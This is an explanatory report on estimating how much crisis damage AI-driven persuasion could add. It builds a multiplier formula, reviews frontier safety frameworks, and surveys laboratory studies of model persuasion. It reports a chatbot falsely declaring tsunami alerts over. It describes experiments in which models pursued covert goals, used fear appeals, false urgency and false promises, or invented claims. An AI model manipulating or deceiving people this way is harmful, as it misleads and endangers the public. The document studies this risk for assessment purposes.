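# Estimating crisis-scale damage from laboratory studies of AI persuasion

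## What a damage multiplier is and why an AI risk assessment would want one

A damage multiplier is the harm from an attack or accident once the public has reacted to it, divided by the harm in some comparison case. Risk analysts used such ratios before chatbots existed, for instance in work on radiological "dirty bombs", which can cost a city more through people's avoidance of the area than through the blast. In laboratory studies, a short conversation with a language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, shifts some people's opinions and gets a few of them to take small real-world actions. An attacker might use the same ability on a frightened public during a physical or cyber attack, and a risk assessor may want to know how much harm that would add.

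In an invented case, a cyberattack stops a distributor's fuel deliveries to a region of one million people for two days. The direct harm, meaning the damage before anyone reacts, is $10 million in repairs and lost sales. The filling stations hold enough fuel for two days of ordinary driving, but drivers hear about the attack, some fill their tanks early, a few stations run dry, and nurses and couriers miss shifts. If the attacker also uses AI systems to post messages and hold conversations that overstate the shortage, some drivers who would have waited to refuel join the queues. An assessment of the AI systems needs to estimate the harm from those extra drivers, which is only part of the harm from the queues, and perhaps a small part.

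AI-made falsehoods already circulate during real emergencies, though they don't always come from an attacker. On 29 July 2025, after a powerful earthquake off Russia's coast, tsunami alerts reached phones around the Pacific Rim. *AI misinformation is threatening emergency communications. Here's how to fix that* (Beaty, 2025) reports that AI-generated videos of giant waves filled social media within minutes, and that many drew millions of views. Meanwhile Grok, the social network X's chatbot, wrongly told users that the alerts were over. The videos could have made people flee who were already safe, and Grok's error could have kept people on a beach. Beaty reports views but not how many people fled or stayed because of what they saw, which is a typical gap. The practice has continued. In September 2026, Lead Stories' *Prebunk* (2026) described a run of viral posts with made-up severe-weather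 warnings for single American states.

### Terms from the laboratory

Google DeepMind's *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026) illustrates most of the statistical vocabulary. It reports nine studies with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Participants rated a belief about public policy, finance or health from 0 to 100. Some then talked with a model that had a covert goal of moving them to one side, while others turned over information cards. Everyone rated the belief again and then faced two choices about acting on it, one with money at stake.

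An *attitude* is what a person thinks or feels about something, here the rating. A *behavior* is what the person does, here the decision about the money. The *treatment effect* is the average difference in an outcome between people randomly assigned to receive an intervention and people randomly assigned not to. Random assignment makes the two groups alike on average, so the intervention is the likely cause of any difference between them.

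Studies usually report effects on behavior in *percentage points*. If 4% of the comparison group act and 6% of the treated group do, the effect is 2 percentage points. This is also a 50% increase, but an assessor can't use that figure without the baseline rate, the share of people who would act without the persuasive message. Studies often report effects on attitudes in *standard deviations*. The standard deviation measures how widely people's answers spread around their average. If ratings have a standard deviation of 25 points, a shift of 5 points is 0.2 standard deviations. Researchers can use this unit to compare studies that used different scales, but it doesn't measure how many drivers will join a queue.

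The *counterfactual* is what would have happened otherwise. An experiment estimates it with a control group, but a city in a crisis has none. The analyst also has to choose which alternative to compare against. The study by Akbulut and colleagues used one-sided information cards as the comparison, so the treatment effect is what a conversation with the model adds to slanted written material. The effect would probably have been larger if the comparison had been with people who had read nothing. The slanted cards are the more useful comparison for a damage estimate because an attacker without AI can still write slanted posts.

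### Two multipliers that are easy to confuse

The *total behavioral multiplier* is total harm, including harm from the public's reaction, divided by direct harm. The *AI-attributable multiplier* is total harm from an attack with AI-driven persuasion divided by total harm from the same attack, by the same attacker, without that persuasion.

In the fuel case, suppose 50,000 drivers would fill up early whatever the attacker posted, and each early fill-up costs the region $200. These fill-ups add $10 million to the $10 million of direct harm. Suppose the AI campaign then leads 2,500 more drivers to fill up early, which adds $0.5 million. Total harm is $20.5 million, so the total behavioral multiplier is 2.05 and the AI-attributable multiplier is 1.025. An assessor who took the first figure for the effect of AI would attribute $10.5 million of damage to the AI system, 21 times the $0.5 million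 it caused.

The total behavioral multiplier is easy to mistake for the AI-attributable one because historical accounts of hoarding, bank runs and mass flight describe the whole public reaction. The crowds in those accounts mostly had no AI system talking to them. Shoppers emptied supermarket shelves in the spring of 2020, for example, more than two years before the release of ChatGPT. News of an attack also reaches nearly everyone in the region, whereas an attacker's messages reach only some people and persuade only some of those. It is therefore safer to start by assuming that most of the public reaction would happen anyway, and that the AI-attributable multiplier could be barely above 1 even when the total multiplier is large.

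A ratio near 1 can still represent a lot of harm. The same multiplier of 1.025 adds $500 million to the damage from a $20 billion disaster, so an estimate should give the difference in harm alongside the ratio. The total behavioral multiplier can also become very large or undefined when direct harm, its denominator, is at or near zero, as in a pure hoax. Either ratio can fall below 1, for example if an AI system reduced the damage by persuading people to evacuate in time.

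### The chain from message to extra harm

To get from a laboratory effect to a multiplier, an assessor first estimates the number of extra acts, A:

A = N × e × Δp × c / (1 − R)

N is the population. Effective exposure, e, is the share of the population that receives a message and attends to it before it is too late to act. Δp is the laboratory effect converted to the action in question, here early refueling. The crisis modifier, c, is the factor by which fear, uncertainty and time pressure raise or lower an effect measured in calm conditions. R is the follow-on rate, the average number of further acts that one person's act prompts in others.

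With N at one million and e at 10%, the campaign reaches 100,000 people in time. A Δp of 2 percentage points means that 2,000 of them act who otherwise would not have. If c is 1, the crisis doesn't change that number. With R at 0.2, those 2,000 drivers prompt 400 others to imitate them, who prompt 80, who prompt 16, and so on. The sum 1 + R + R² + R³ + … equals 1 / (1 − R) whenever R is below 1, so the total is 2,000 / 0.8, or 2,500. The total rises steeply as R approaches 1, reaching 4,000 acts at an R of 0.5 and 20,000 at 0.9. If R is 1 or more, the sum grows without limit and the formula no longer applies, though in practice the acts would stop when people or fuel ran out.

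The second stage turns acts into harm. Let B be the number of acts that would occur anyway, including any that the attacker could prompt without AI, and let D be the damage function, the relation between how many people act and how much harm results. Then:

AI-attributable multiplier = D(B + A) / D(B)

Total behavioral multiplier = D(B + A) / D(0)

D(0) is the direct harm, since nobody has yet reacted. The fuel case used the simplest damage function, a straight line that starts at $10 million and rises by $200 with each act. If the stations could instead absorb at most 51,000 early fill-ups, the 50,000 drivers who come anyway would do no harm, and the extra 2,500 would cause the whole shortage. The AI-attributable multiplier could then be large even with the same A.

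| Symbol | Quantity | Unit | Evidence that could supply it |
|---|---|---|---|
| N | Population that could act | People | Census data, customer records, maps of the affected area |
| e | Effective exposure | Share, 0 to 1 | Platform logs, audience surveys, studies of how fast alerts and rumors travel |
| Δp | Laboratory effect, converted to the action | Percentage points (2 points enters as 0.02) | Randomized experiments, plus data on how far attitudes predict acts |
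| c | Crisis modifier | Ratio; 1 means no change | Experiments under threat or time pressure, studies of past emergencies |
| R | Follow-on rate | Further acts per act; below 1 | Timed records of purchases, withdrawals or departures; models of imitation |
| A | Extra acts due to AI persuasion | Acts | The formula |
| B | Acts that would occur anyway | Acts | Records of comparable incidents without AI persuasion |
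| D | Damage function | Dollars, injuries or deaths, for a given number of acts | Engineering and economic models, losses in past events |

When the dangerous choice is to do nothing, as with Grok's false all-clear, the "acts" to count are failures to leave.

The formula separates the assumptions so that a critic can dispute them one at a time, but it is not a theory of how crowds work. Its factors may depend on one another, in which case multiplying their averages gives a wrong answer. Suppose half the region has an exposure of 20% but cannot be persuaded, while the other half would shift by 4 points if it saw a message but never sees one. Average exposure is still 10% and the average effect is still 2 points, so the formula gives 2,000 acts before imitation. The true number is zero, because nobody who sees a message can be persuaded. It would be 4,000 if the exposed half were also the persuadable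 half.

Fear similarly affects several factors at once. It may raise c, but it also raises B, and a message can't persuade people who were going to act anyway. If 70% of drivers would refuel early on the news alone, a message can add at most 30 percentage points. R may also rise once drivers can see the queues from the road. An assessor can account for some of this by splitting the population into groups or letting one factor vary with another, but this requires evidence that is harder to find than the averages were.

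### Why developers and regulators would want the number

Companies that build the most capable AI models publish rules for deciding when a model has become dangerous enough to need extra protection. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (version of 17 April 2026) sets "critical capability levels", at which a model without safeguards may pose a heightened risk of severe harm. One of these levels, which the company labels exploratory, covers harmful manipulation. A model reaches it if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts" and this would reasonably result in "additional expected harm at severe scale". Google DeepMind gives no figure for "severe", but a footnote defines "additional" as relative to a baseline without generative AI. The AI-attributable multiplier makes the same comparison, expressed as a ratio instead of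 a difference.

The company's experiments address the first half of that definition, the change in beliefs and behavior, but not the harm at scale. Akbulut and colleagues kept the stakes low, partly because inflicting real harm on participants would be unethical, and reasoned that small harms to individuals may add up to a large one for society. The chain is a way to check whether they do. King (2026) cautioned in *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, Google DeepMind's announcement of the study, that behavior in a controlled laboratory does not necessarily predict behavior outside it.

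A multiplier estimate could also test the framework's premise that harm from manipulation unfolds relatively slowly and that society can defend itself. Google DeepMind uses this premise to argue against very costly protection of manipulative models from theft. The premise seems reasonable for a campaign that lasts months, but much less obviously right for a fuel panic that is over in two days.

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary way for developers to comply with the EU's AI Act. It has 29 signatories, including Google and OpenAI, according to *GPAI Signatory Taskforce* (2026). Signatories must always assess four risks, which a summary by CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, lists as harmful manipulation, weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of human control over a model. The Code's text, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's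 *Safety & Security Chapter*, defines the manipulation risk as the "strategic distortion of human behaviour or beliefs", whether the target is the public at large or a few people who make very important decisions. Signatories must write scenarios for this risk, model how it could happen, and "estimate the probability and severity of harm".

Of the documents described here, only the Code obliges a developer to estimate how much harm manipulation would do. The estimate can be a word such as "moderate", or a range of probabilities beside a range of damage in euros. Even a signatory who writes "moderate" has assumed something, at least implicitly, about how many people a campaign would reach and how many of them would act. The Code also calls for measurable tiers of capability for this risk and a safety margin for uncertainty in the assessment. A signatory would probably struggle to justify the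 size of that margin without some idea of the range of possible harm.

OpenAI has moved the other way. Its first Preparedness Framework, the company's rulebook for severe risks, tracked persuasion as one of four categories. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes the top threshold as content able to "convince almost anyone to take action" on certain beliefs. In the chain's terms, that is a Δp close to 100 points. This is a strange choice of threshold, because 2 points across 100,000 people yields as many acts as 100 points across 2,000.

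The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) dropped persuasion as a category. It covers risks that are plausible, measurable, severe, "net new", and either instantaneous or irremediable. Severe means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Net new means that the same actor could not get the same result, at that scale and cost, with existing tools such as those of 2021. OpenAI wrote that persuasion risks do not fit the criteria, without discussing each criterion, and that many of the problems need societal solutions. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) left persuasion to rules on model behavior, limits on political campaigning and investigations of misuse. Shyam Krishna of RAND Europe, quoted in Fortune (2025), read this as a possible shift toward treating persuasion as a societal and regulatory issue.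 thezvi agreed that society has to respond but denied that this excuses OpenAI.

In that dispute, whether AI persuasion is net new depends on the AI-attributable multiplier, measured against an attacker with 2021 tools, and whether it is severe depends on the size of D(B + A). Persuasion may come closest to meeting the "instantaneous" criterion in a crisis, because the harm arrives within hours. This does not prove that OpenAI was wrong to drop the category, since a multiplier of 1.025 would support the decision for all but enormous attacks. The framework may change again. OpenAI was rewriting it in August 2026, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026), but still used it on 1 September, in *Path to Astra*, to rate a new model's hacking ability.

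Legal duties have meanwhile brought manipulation back into OpenAI's documents. Its 2026 *Frontier Governance Framework*, which also serves as the public summary of its compliance with the EU Code, lists harmful manipulation as one of four systemic risks. OpenAI states there that it currently estimates the severity and probability of harm for the other three, and that its approach to manipulation is at an early stage. It publishes tiers for the other three but not for manipulation, which it thinks monitoring after release may address better than testing before it. The Code requires OpenAI to estimate the risk, but the public record contains no such estimate for manipulation.

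This document also sets a far lower bar for severe harm, counting risks that a model will "materially contribute" to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident. If an attack would cause $900 million in losses without AI persuasion, an AI-attributable multiplier just above 1.11 would take it past $1 billion, while reaching the hundreds of billions in the Preparedness Framework would take a multiplier of more than 200. If an attack would pass $1 billion anyway, assessors must still decide whether the model's contribution was material, and they can't determine that from a total behavioral multiplier.

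## What laboratory studies of AI persuasion measure

The fuel case assumed a Δp of 2 percentage points. Some experiments report effects of 10 points or more, but using one of those values in the formula would usually be a mistake. Most of these experiments measure opinions, and the headline figure often compares a conversation with an AI system to no persuasion at all.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest of these experiments. The researchers recruited 76,977 British adults through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and tested 19 language models on 707 political issues. Each participant rated their agreement with a position on one issue, chatted for an average of nine minutes with a model instructed to argue for it, and rated their agreement again. A control group had no persuasive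 conversation. On a scale from 0 to 100, the average version of the treatment moved people 9.4 points toward the model's position, and the most persuasive versions moved them 15.9.

### What the outcome counts

These effects are points on an agreement scale, although the study calls them percentage points. An average shift of 9.4 could mean that everyone moved a little, or that one person in ten changed their mind almost completely. Someone who moves from 20 to 30 still disagrees. To estimate Δp from such an average, an assessor also has to know how many people crossed the threshold for acting, which the average doesn't show.

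In a study of behavior, a percentage point can measure a different quantity. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI systems with human persuaders in four experiments with 6,923 participants. In the last experiment, participants chatted about the charity Save the Children with Claude Opus 4.6 or a professional fundraiser, then decided how much of a £1 bonus to give away, so each percentage point was a penny per person. Compared with people who had chatted about something neutral, those who talked to the model gave 21.3 percentage points more of the bonus, and those who talked to a fundraiser gave 6.6 more.

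The share of people who gave anything is a closer match to Δp than the average amount given, and the model beat the fundraisers by 6 points on that share. Much of its lead in pennies came from larger gifts by people who gave. In a fuel panic the share matters more, since most drivers either join the queue or stay at home. The donation was also low-stakes, by the researchers' own description, and a participant who gave away the whole bonus lost £1 that they had only just received. A driver who leaves work to queue for an hour gives up considerably more, and so does a family that flees its home.

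Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind report effects on both beliefs and actions as odds ratios. The odds of an action are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't, and an odds ratio divides one group's odds by another's. If 4% of the comparison group act, an odds ratio of 2 means that about 7.7% of the other group do, a gain of 3.7 percentage points. If 50% of the comparison group act, the same ratio means that about 66.7% of the other group do, a gain of almost 17 points. To apply an odds ratio to a crisis, an assessor therefore needs the baseline rate in the crisis and has to assume that the ratio stays the same there.

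### What the comparison group saw

*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) included a measure of how many people would vote for each candidate. Before elections in the United States, Canada and Poland, the researchers had participants exchange three rounds of messages with a model that argued for one of the two leading candidates, and asked how they would vote if the election were that day. In Canada, people who had talked to the model supporting Mark Carney were 8.4 percentage points more likely to choose him than people who had talked to the model supporting his rival, Pierre Poilievre. The same difference was 3.1 points for Kamala Harris in the United States and 9.5 points for Rafał Trzaskowski in Poland.

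None of these three experiments had a neutral group, so each figure combines the effects of persuasion in two opposite directions. When the researchers compared the pro-Carney group's answers before and after the chat, the gain was 5.0 points instead of 8.4. The smaller figure is closer to what one attacker with one message could achieve, but it is less reliable. Without a neutral group, the researchers cannot tell how much of the change came from the arguments and how much from other causes, such as participants wanting to please them.

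Estimating the AI-attributable multiplier also requires a comparison with what the same attacker would do without AI. The 2025 study by Hackenburg and colleagues includes a relevant comparison, because some participants read a 200-word persuasive message instead of chatting. A conversation with the model GPT-4o moved people 2.9 points (41%) more than its written message did, and with GPT-4.5 the gain was 3.6 points (52%). These figures imply that the message alone moved people by about 7 points. AI systems wrote the messages, but a person could also write a message of that length. If an attacker could have moved people 7 points with a leaflet, an assessor who credited AI with the full 10-point effect of a conversation would overstate its contribution about threefold.

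Even the 3-point difference is in some dispute. Argyle, Busby and colleagues found in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (2025) that interactive exchanges on American political controversies were not clearly more persuasive than a generic message. Hackenburg and colleagues' result is probably the better guide for political opinions, because their sample was far larger and small studies easily miss a difference of this size.

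The 2026 experiments come closer still to the right comparison. Hackenburg and colleagues recruited ordinary Prolific users as persuaders, along with the winners of a persuasion tournament, professional fundraisers and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. They offered the more skilled groups prizes of up to £1,000. AI moved political opinions about 13 points more than a neutral chat did, compared with 8.3 for the debaters, 6.9 for the fundraisers and 4.7 for the ordinary users. AI's lead was 8.2 points over an untrained person and 4.6 over a debater. To choose between these figures, the assessor has to decide whether the attacker would otherwise employ untrained people or debaters.

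AI's measured lead over human persuaders may be slightly too large for estimating crisis-scale damage. The researchers disabled copying and pasting to keep the human persuaders from using AI-written text, but an attacker's staff could paste prepared answers. However, a person can hold only a limited number of conversations at once, and per-conversation figures leave out the resulting difference in cost and reach.

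### Who took part and what they were paid for

Participants in the 2026 study earned about £12 an hour. The researchers excluded anyone who failed an engagement check, and nobody could end a chat before the second exchange. Because participants were paid for their attention, close to 100% of them were effectively exposed, in the chain's terms. Participants in the 2025 study could leave after two exchanges for the same fee, and they stayed for seven on average. But in both papers, the researchers doubt that people would sustain such conversations outside a paid survey. An assessor who uses the measured effects should therefore count as exposed only people who would give a message comparable attention.

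Starting opinions also matter, since people who already agree have little room to move. For one part of the 2025 study, Hackenburg and colleagues picked issues with moderate public support so that opinions could shift either way. Opinions had less room to shift in the American election experiment. In a *Nature* commentary, *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, Vargiu and Nai (2025) put its average effect at 2 to 3 points on a 100-point scale of candidate preference, which they still consider larger than the average effect of political advertising.

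News reports tend to quote results for the groups whose views shifted most. Free Malaysia Today's *Studies show AI chatbots can influence voters* (2025) reports a shift of almost 4 points among Trump supporters who talked to the pro-Harris model, and up to 10 among opposition supporters in Canada and Poland. Waldron's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* (2026) reports shifts of 10 points or more in many cases, also among voters who opposed the candidate. These effects are real, but an assessor who applied them to everyone in a region would be treating the whole population as opponents whose views had room to shift.

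Lin and colleagues found double-digit effects in a smaller experiment on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalize psychedelic drugs. The effects may have been larger there because people had less firm views on psychedelics than on Trump and Harris. Beliefs about whether a filling station will run dry tomorrow may be just as unsettled. If so, the election figures would be too low for a crisis. None of these experiments tested a belief of that kind.

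What participants believed about the AI also matters. According to the supplementary methods of Lin and colleagues, researchers in the American election experiment told participants beforehand that the AI was neutral and revealed its instructions only afterward. A press release, Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), states instead that participants in the election experiments knew the AI would try to persuade them, but the methods are the more reliable source. If the methods are right, the American result applies to people who had little reason to be wary. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* reports that a chatbot persuades less well when people think it has a political slant. A public that suspects an enemy of flooding its phones with messages might be warier than the participants in either study.

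### Facts, speed and the model tested

In the 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues randomly varied the style of argument that the models used. A style heavy on facts and evidence moved opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 points for simply instructing the model to be persuasive. Across styles, each additional claim that a fact-checker could verify or refute was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. The election experiments showed a similar pattern. In Canada, the pro-Poilievre model raised the share intending to vote for him by 7.2 points when it could use facts, and by 2.5 points when the researchers told it not to.

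The claims did not have to be true to persuade people. Hackenburg and colleagues rated 81% of all claims as accurate, but for a March 2025 version of GPT-4o the share was 62% when it concentrated on facts and 78% when it used other styles. A model instructed to invent information made more false claims but was not measurably more persuasive. Falsehoods seem to have been mostly a by-product of making many claims quickly.

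The 2026 study tested whether AI persuades better than people because it writes more. The AI systems wrote replies of 294 words in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human length and speed, the number of checkable claims per conversation dropped from about 37 to 12, and the AI's 4.1-point lead over debaters who had trained against it disappeared.

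This makes it hard to apply the laboratory effect to an emergency. Someone checking their phone in a fuel queue will not read 37 claims. If the crisis forces messages to be short, AI's per-person advantage over a skilled human writer may be close to zero, even though both can persuade. Earlier petition experiments by some of the same researchers give another reason for caution, because they found fact-heavy conversations less effective at prompting political action.

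The measured effect also depends on the version of the model. In the 2025 study, the August 2024 version of GPT-4o moved opinions by 8.6 points and the March 2025 version by 11.8, although the researchers believe the two are the same size. A tenfold increase in the computing power used for training was associated with an increase of only 1.6 points. Additional training for persuasion raised a small, freely available model from about 6 points to about 9, so the results for a standard commercial model are not an upper limit on how persuasive an attacker's model could be. The 2026 study tested later models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, but it used ten issues and a different control group, so the rise from 9.4 points to about 13 between the studies doesn't measure how much the models' persuasiveness increased.

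### How much results vary between settings

*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled 12 estimates from seven studies that compared AI with human persuaders. The average difference was 0.02 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from -0.05 to 0.09. This means that the AI systems persuaded about as well as people did, not that they failed to persuade.

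The spread of the estimates is more informative than their average. About 76% of the variation among the 12 estimates reflected real differences between the studies rather than chance. The confidence interval describes the average over past studies, and the effect in a new setting could easily fall outside it. Hölbling and colleagues tried to explain the variation by which model was used, the topic, and whether people held a conversation or read a single message. Together these factors accounted for 82% of the real differences, but they warn that an analysis with so many factors and so few studies may have fitted noise.

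The meta-analysis's literature search ended in May 2025, and the newest model it covered was Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Seven of its 12 estimates came from single messages, where AI can't benefit from its speed in conversation. The much larger AI advantage in the 2026 experiments is therefore compatible with the meta-analysis, and those experiments deserve more weight for conversations with recent models.

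Akbulut and colleagues used Google's Gemini 3 Pro throughout and still found large differences between topics. Talking to the model had the strongest effects on financial decisions, weaker effects on public policy and the weakest on health. In one health comparison, the model was worse than the information cards at strengthening people's existing preferences. The health effects may look weak partly because the cards in those studies were reviews from focus groups, which participants found unusually convincing. Participants also rated the model as more repetitive and less knowledgeable about health, perhaps because of its built-in safeguards.

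Behavior was harder to shift than belief. The researchers ran six tests of whether behavior differed between experimental groups, two for each subject, and found a difference in only two. People who had talked to the model were more willing to sign a policy petition and to stake a small bonus on their chosen investment. There was no significant difference in donations, requests for professional advice or paid trials of a health supplement. An assessor who saw only the belief results would expect more behavior change than the study found.

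Results in India also differed significantly from those in Britain or the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons, while most comparisons between Britain and the United States showed no significant difference. Indian participants committed to action more often on health and policy even though their beliefs strengthened less. These tests compared how often people changed their minds or acted, not how much the model added to the effect of the cards, so some of the gap could be a difference in baseline rates. Either way, an assessor can't apply a British Δp to India without new evidence, and nearly all the other numbers in this literature come from Western countries.

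The same experiments suggest that counting manipulative sentences in a model's output is a poor substitute for measuring what people do. For one group of participants, the researchers told the model to use manipulative cues, such as appeals to fear or guilt, false promises and false urgency. For the other, they gave it only the hidden goal and told it not to deceive. On policy questions, 30.3% of the model's replies contained such a cue in the first group and 8.8% in the second, but participants in the two groups changed their beliefs and acted at similar rates. The two versions also did equally well in most of the other comparisons.

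Participants were less likely to change their beliefs when the model appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to when it disparaged an out-group. No cue correlated with behavior. These findings are correlations, and the model may have appealed to fear because participants were already resisting. Nobody in the study was in danger, so the result doesn't show how frightening messages affect people who are.

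### How long effects last and how quickly they arrive

When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants in the 2025 study again after a month, between 36% and 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained. Vargiu and Nai put the figure at roughly one-third for the American election experiment. That estimate is less reliable than it looks because it rests on the finding that people whose preferences moved most during the chat were still furthest from their starting point at the follow-up. When Lin and colleagues compared the pro-Harris and pro-Trump groups directly, about 26% of the effect on candidate preference remained, and they could not distinguish the remaining effect from zero.

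The longest follow-up, in September 2026, took place five to ten months after the conversations. AI's effect on political opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to detect. Hackenburg and colleagues also gave participants in the donation experiment a new £1 bonus after about four and a half months. Neither the model nor the fundraisers had a detectable effect on what people did with it.

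The follow-ups suggest that most of the fading happens early. An effect that fell to 40% of its original size in the first month and kept shrinking at that rate would be down to about 1% after five months, but the 2026 study found 14% left after five to ten months. This comparison is rough because the two studies used different models and issues. The loss could be steep in the first days or even hours, but none of the studies measured opinions again after an hour or a night's sleep, the delays that matter in a two-day fuel shortage.

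The one-month figures hardly matter for such a crisis, because a driver who joins the queue an hour after reading a message has added to the shortage whatever she believes four weeks later. Persistence would matter if people had read the message weeks before the attack. Otherwise, the attention the effect requires matters more, and the laboratory conversations were long. They averaged nine minutes in the 2025 study, and the 2026 medians were 14 minutes for political opinions and 10 for the donation.

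A 200-word message takes about a minute to read, and in the 2025 study it had roughly two-thirds of the effect of a conversation, making it far more efficient per minute of attention. Attackers can already write such messages without AI. Time pressure may therefore reduce the share of the persuasive effect that is due to AI, at least per person reached, and bring the AI-attributable multiplier closer to 1.

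### What each study supplies to the chain

In all four sets of experiments, participants sat alone with a single source. No friend or neighbor joined the chat, no official contradicted the model, and the participants faced no immediate danger.

| Study | What it can supply | Peers and opponents | Fear | Costliest action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) | Change in opinion after a conversation, compared with no persuasion or with a written message | None | None | None; opinions only |
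| Lin and colleagues | Change in stated vote, between models with opposite aims | A real campaign in the background, but no rival voice in the chat | None | None; stated intentions only |
| Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) | AI's lead over human persuaders, in opinions and in the share of people who donate | Human persuaders, but never in the same chat as the AI | None | Giving away up to £1 |
| Akbulut and colleagues | Odds of a belief change or small act, compared with one-sided cards, for three subjects and three countries | None | Appeals to fear, but no danger | Giving up a bonus of up to £3 |
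| Hölbling and colleagues | How far the difference between AI and human persuaders varies from study to study | Not examined | Not examined | Mostly opinions; one study measured compliance in a quiz |

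## From a changed attitude to an act

An assessor can't infer the number of acts from an average shift in opinion alone, because the same shift produces many acts or few depending on how close people already were to acting.

Suppose drivers' inclination to refuel early follows a bell curve, and a driver joins the queue once her inclination crosses a fixed threshold. A message then raises everyone's inclination by 0.4 standard deviations. If the threshold is 1.6 standard deviations above the original average, 5.5% of drivers are past it before the message and 11.5% afterward, a gain of 6 percentage points. If the threshold is 2.8 standard deviations above, the share rises from 0.26% to 0.82%, a gain of about 0.6 points. The message adds about ten times as many drivers to the queue when the threshold is lower, because many more drivers start just below it.

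Some field evidence supports this picture. In *Who Is Mobilized to Vote?*, Arceneaux and Nickerson reanalyzed 11 randomized experiments in which canvassers went door to door urging people to vote. In their model, a canvasser mobilizes only people who are nearly indifferent between voting and staying home, and who those people are depends on the general level of interest in the election. The data fitted the model, in that canvassing raised turnout among people who seldom vote by more in prominent elections than in quiet ones.

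The bell-curve calculation also assumes that persuasion changes people's attitudes but not the threshold at which they act. Recent experiments with AI systems suggest that this assumption is often wrong.

### The petition experiments

*Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence. It reports two experiments with 14,779 British adults, some of whom took part in both. Participants chatted for about seven minutes with a model instructed to get them to sign a real petition, on a subject such as nuclear disarmament or the treatment of pigs, without revealing that aim. A control group chatted about something neutral, such as recycling. To sign, people had to go to a separate website, enter a name and email address, and agree to receive updates from the sponsoring organization. The researchers counted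 only people who completed every step.

In the first experiment, with 8,000 participants in September 2025, people who had talked to the persuasive model were 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign a petition than the control group. In the second, with 9,950 participants in March 2026, the difference was 19.7 points. The second experiment used different prompts, a partly different set of models and two new petitions, so the increase doesn't measure how much AI systems improved in six months.

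Support for the petitions rose by only 0.15 standard deviations in the second experiment. In the bell-curve model, a shift of that size can move at most 6% of people across a fixed line, wherever the line is. Signing actually rose by more than three times that much. The conversations must have done something besides raising support, perhaps convincing existing supporters that signing was worth the trouble. An assessor who derived Δp from the attitude result would have badly underestimated the number of signatures.

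It would be just as risky to use 19.7 points as the Δp for a crisis, since signing takes a minute and an email address. The first experiment also measured other acts. People who had talked to the persuasive model gave 4.9 percentage points more of a small bonus to the sponsoring organization, about 8 pence each. They also made 2.3 more clicks in a tedious task that raised 3 pence per click, up to 100 clicks, but that effect was no longer statistically significant when the researchers left out a petition on child poverty. These outcomes have different units, so they can't be strictly ranked, but they give no reason to expect double-digit effects on acts that take real effort. Hackenburg and colleagues describe the behaviors as relatively undemanding and leave open whether the effects extend to higher stakes.

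The control group had a neutral chat, so the 19.7 points include whatever a human campaigner could have achieved. The researchers reviewed other randomized experiments on petition signing and found that the effects in their own study were comparable to those of canvassers and direct messages, and in many cases larger. The later donation experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues, in which a model outperformed professional fundraisers, is better suited to isolating what AI adds beyond a human campaigner.

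### Opinions and acts across conditions

Hackenburg and colleagues found no clear evidence that the conversations that change the most minds also prompt the most acts. If they did, an assessor could at least use opinion studies to rank models and campaigns. The first experiment had 15 conditions, combining five models with three kinds of persuasive conversation. Across these conditions, the correlation between the effect on support and the effect on signing was 0.05, where 1 is a perfect linear relation and 0 is none. Across the eight persuasion strategies in the second experiment, it was 0.18. Neither correlation was distinguishable from zero.

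Fifteen and eight data points are very few for a correlation. By the usual approximation, the 95% confidence interval runs from about -0.47 to 0.55 for the first experiment and from -0.60 to 0.79 for the second, so a fairly strong positive relation remains possible. The eight strategies also had similar effects on signing, from 16.2 to 23.7 points, which left little variation for attitudes to explain. The researchers planned the correlation analysis in advance only for the second experiment.

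The results on information are harder to dismiss. Across the same conditions, how much participants said they had learned correlated strongly with the effect on support (0.87 in the first experiment and 0.85 in the second) but not with the effect on signing (-0.15 and -0.16). The design could evidently detect a strong relation where one existed. In the first experiment, models that focused on facts about the issue raised support by 0.20 standard deviations, compared with 0.07 for models with other persuasive instructions, yet both groups increased signing by about the same amount, 12 and 13 points. In the second, the fact-based strategy was among the best at changing attitudes and the worst at getting signatures. With about a thousand participants per strategy, this comparison deserves more weight than a correlation across eight data points.

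This complicates the finding that AI persuades better than people because it makes more checkable claims. If claims change opinions but not acts, AI's lead over human persuaders in opinion studies may not carry over to acts. An evaluation that ranks models by how much they change opinions could also rank their danger wrongly. But the correlations compare whole conditions, so they don't show whether the individuals who changed their minds were the ones who signed.

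In exploratory analyses, the two effects also appeared largely in different people. Attitudes shifted mostly among participants who had not supported the petition beforehand, while the increase in signing came mostly from those who had. Supporters had less room to move up the attitude scale, but the researchers checked and concluded that this didn't explain the pattern. Political scientists draw a similar distinction between persuasion, which changes minds, and mobilization, which gets people to act on views they already hold.

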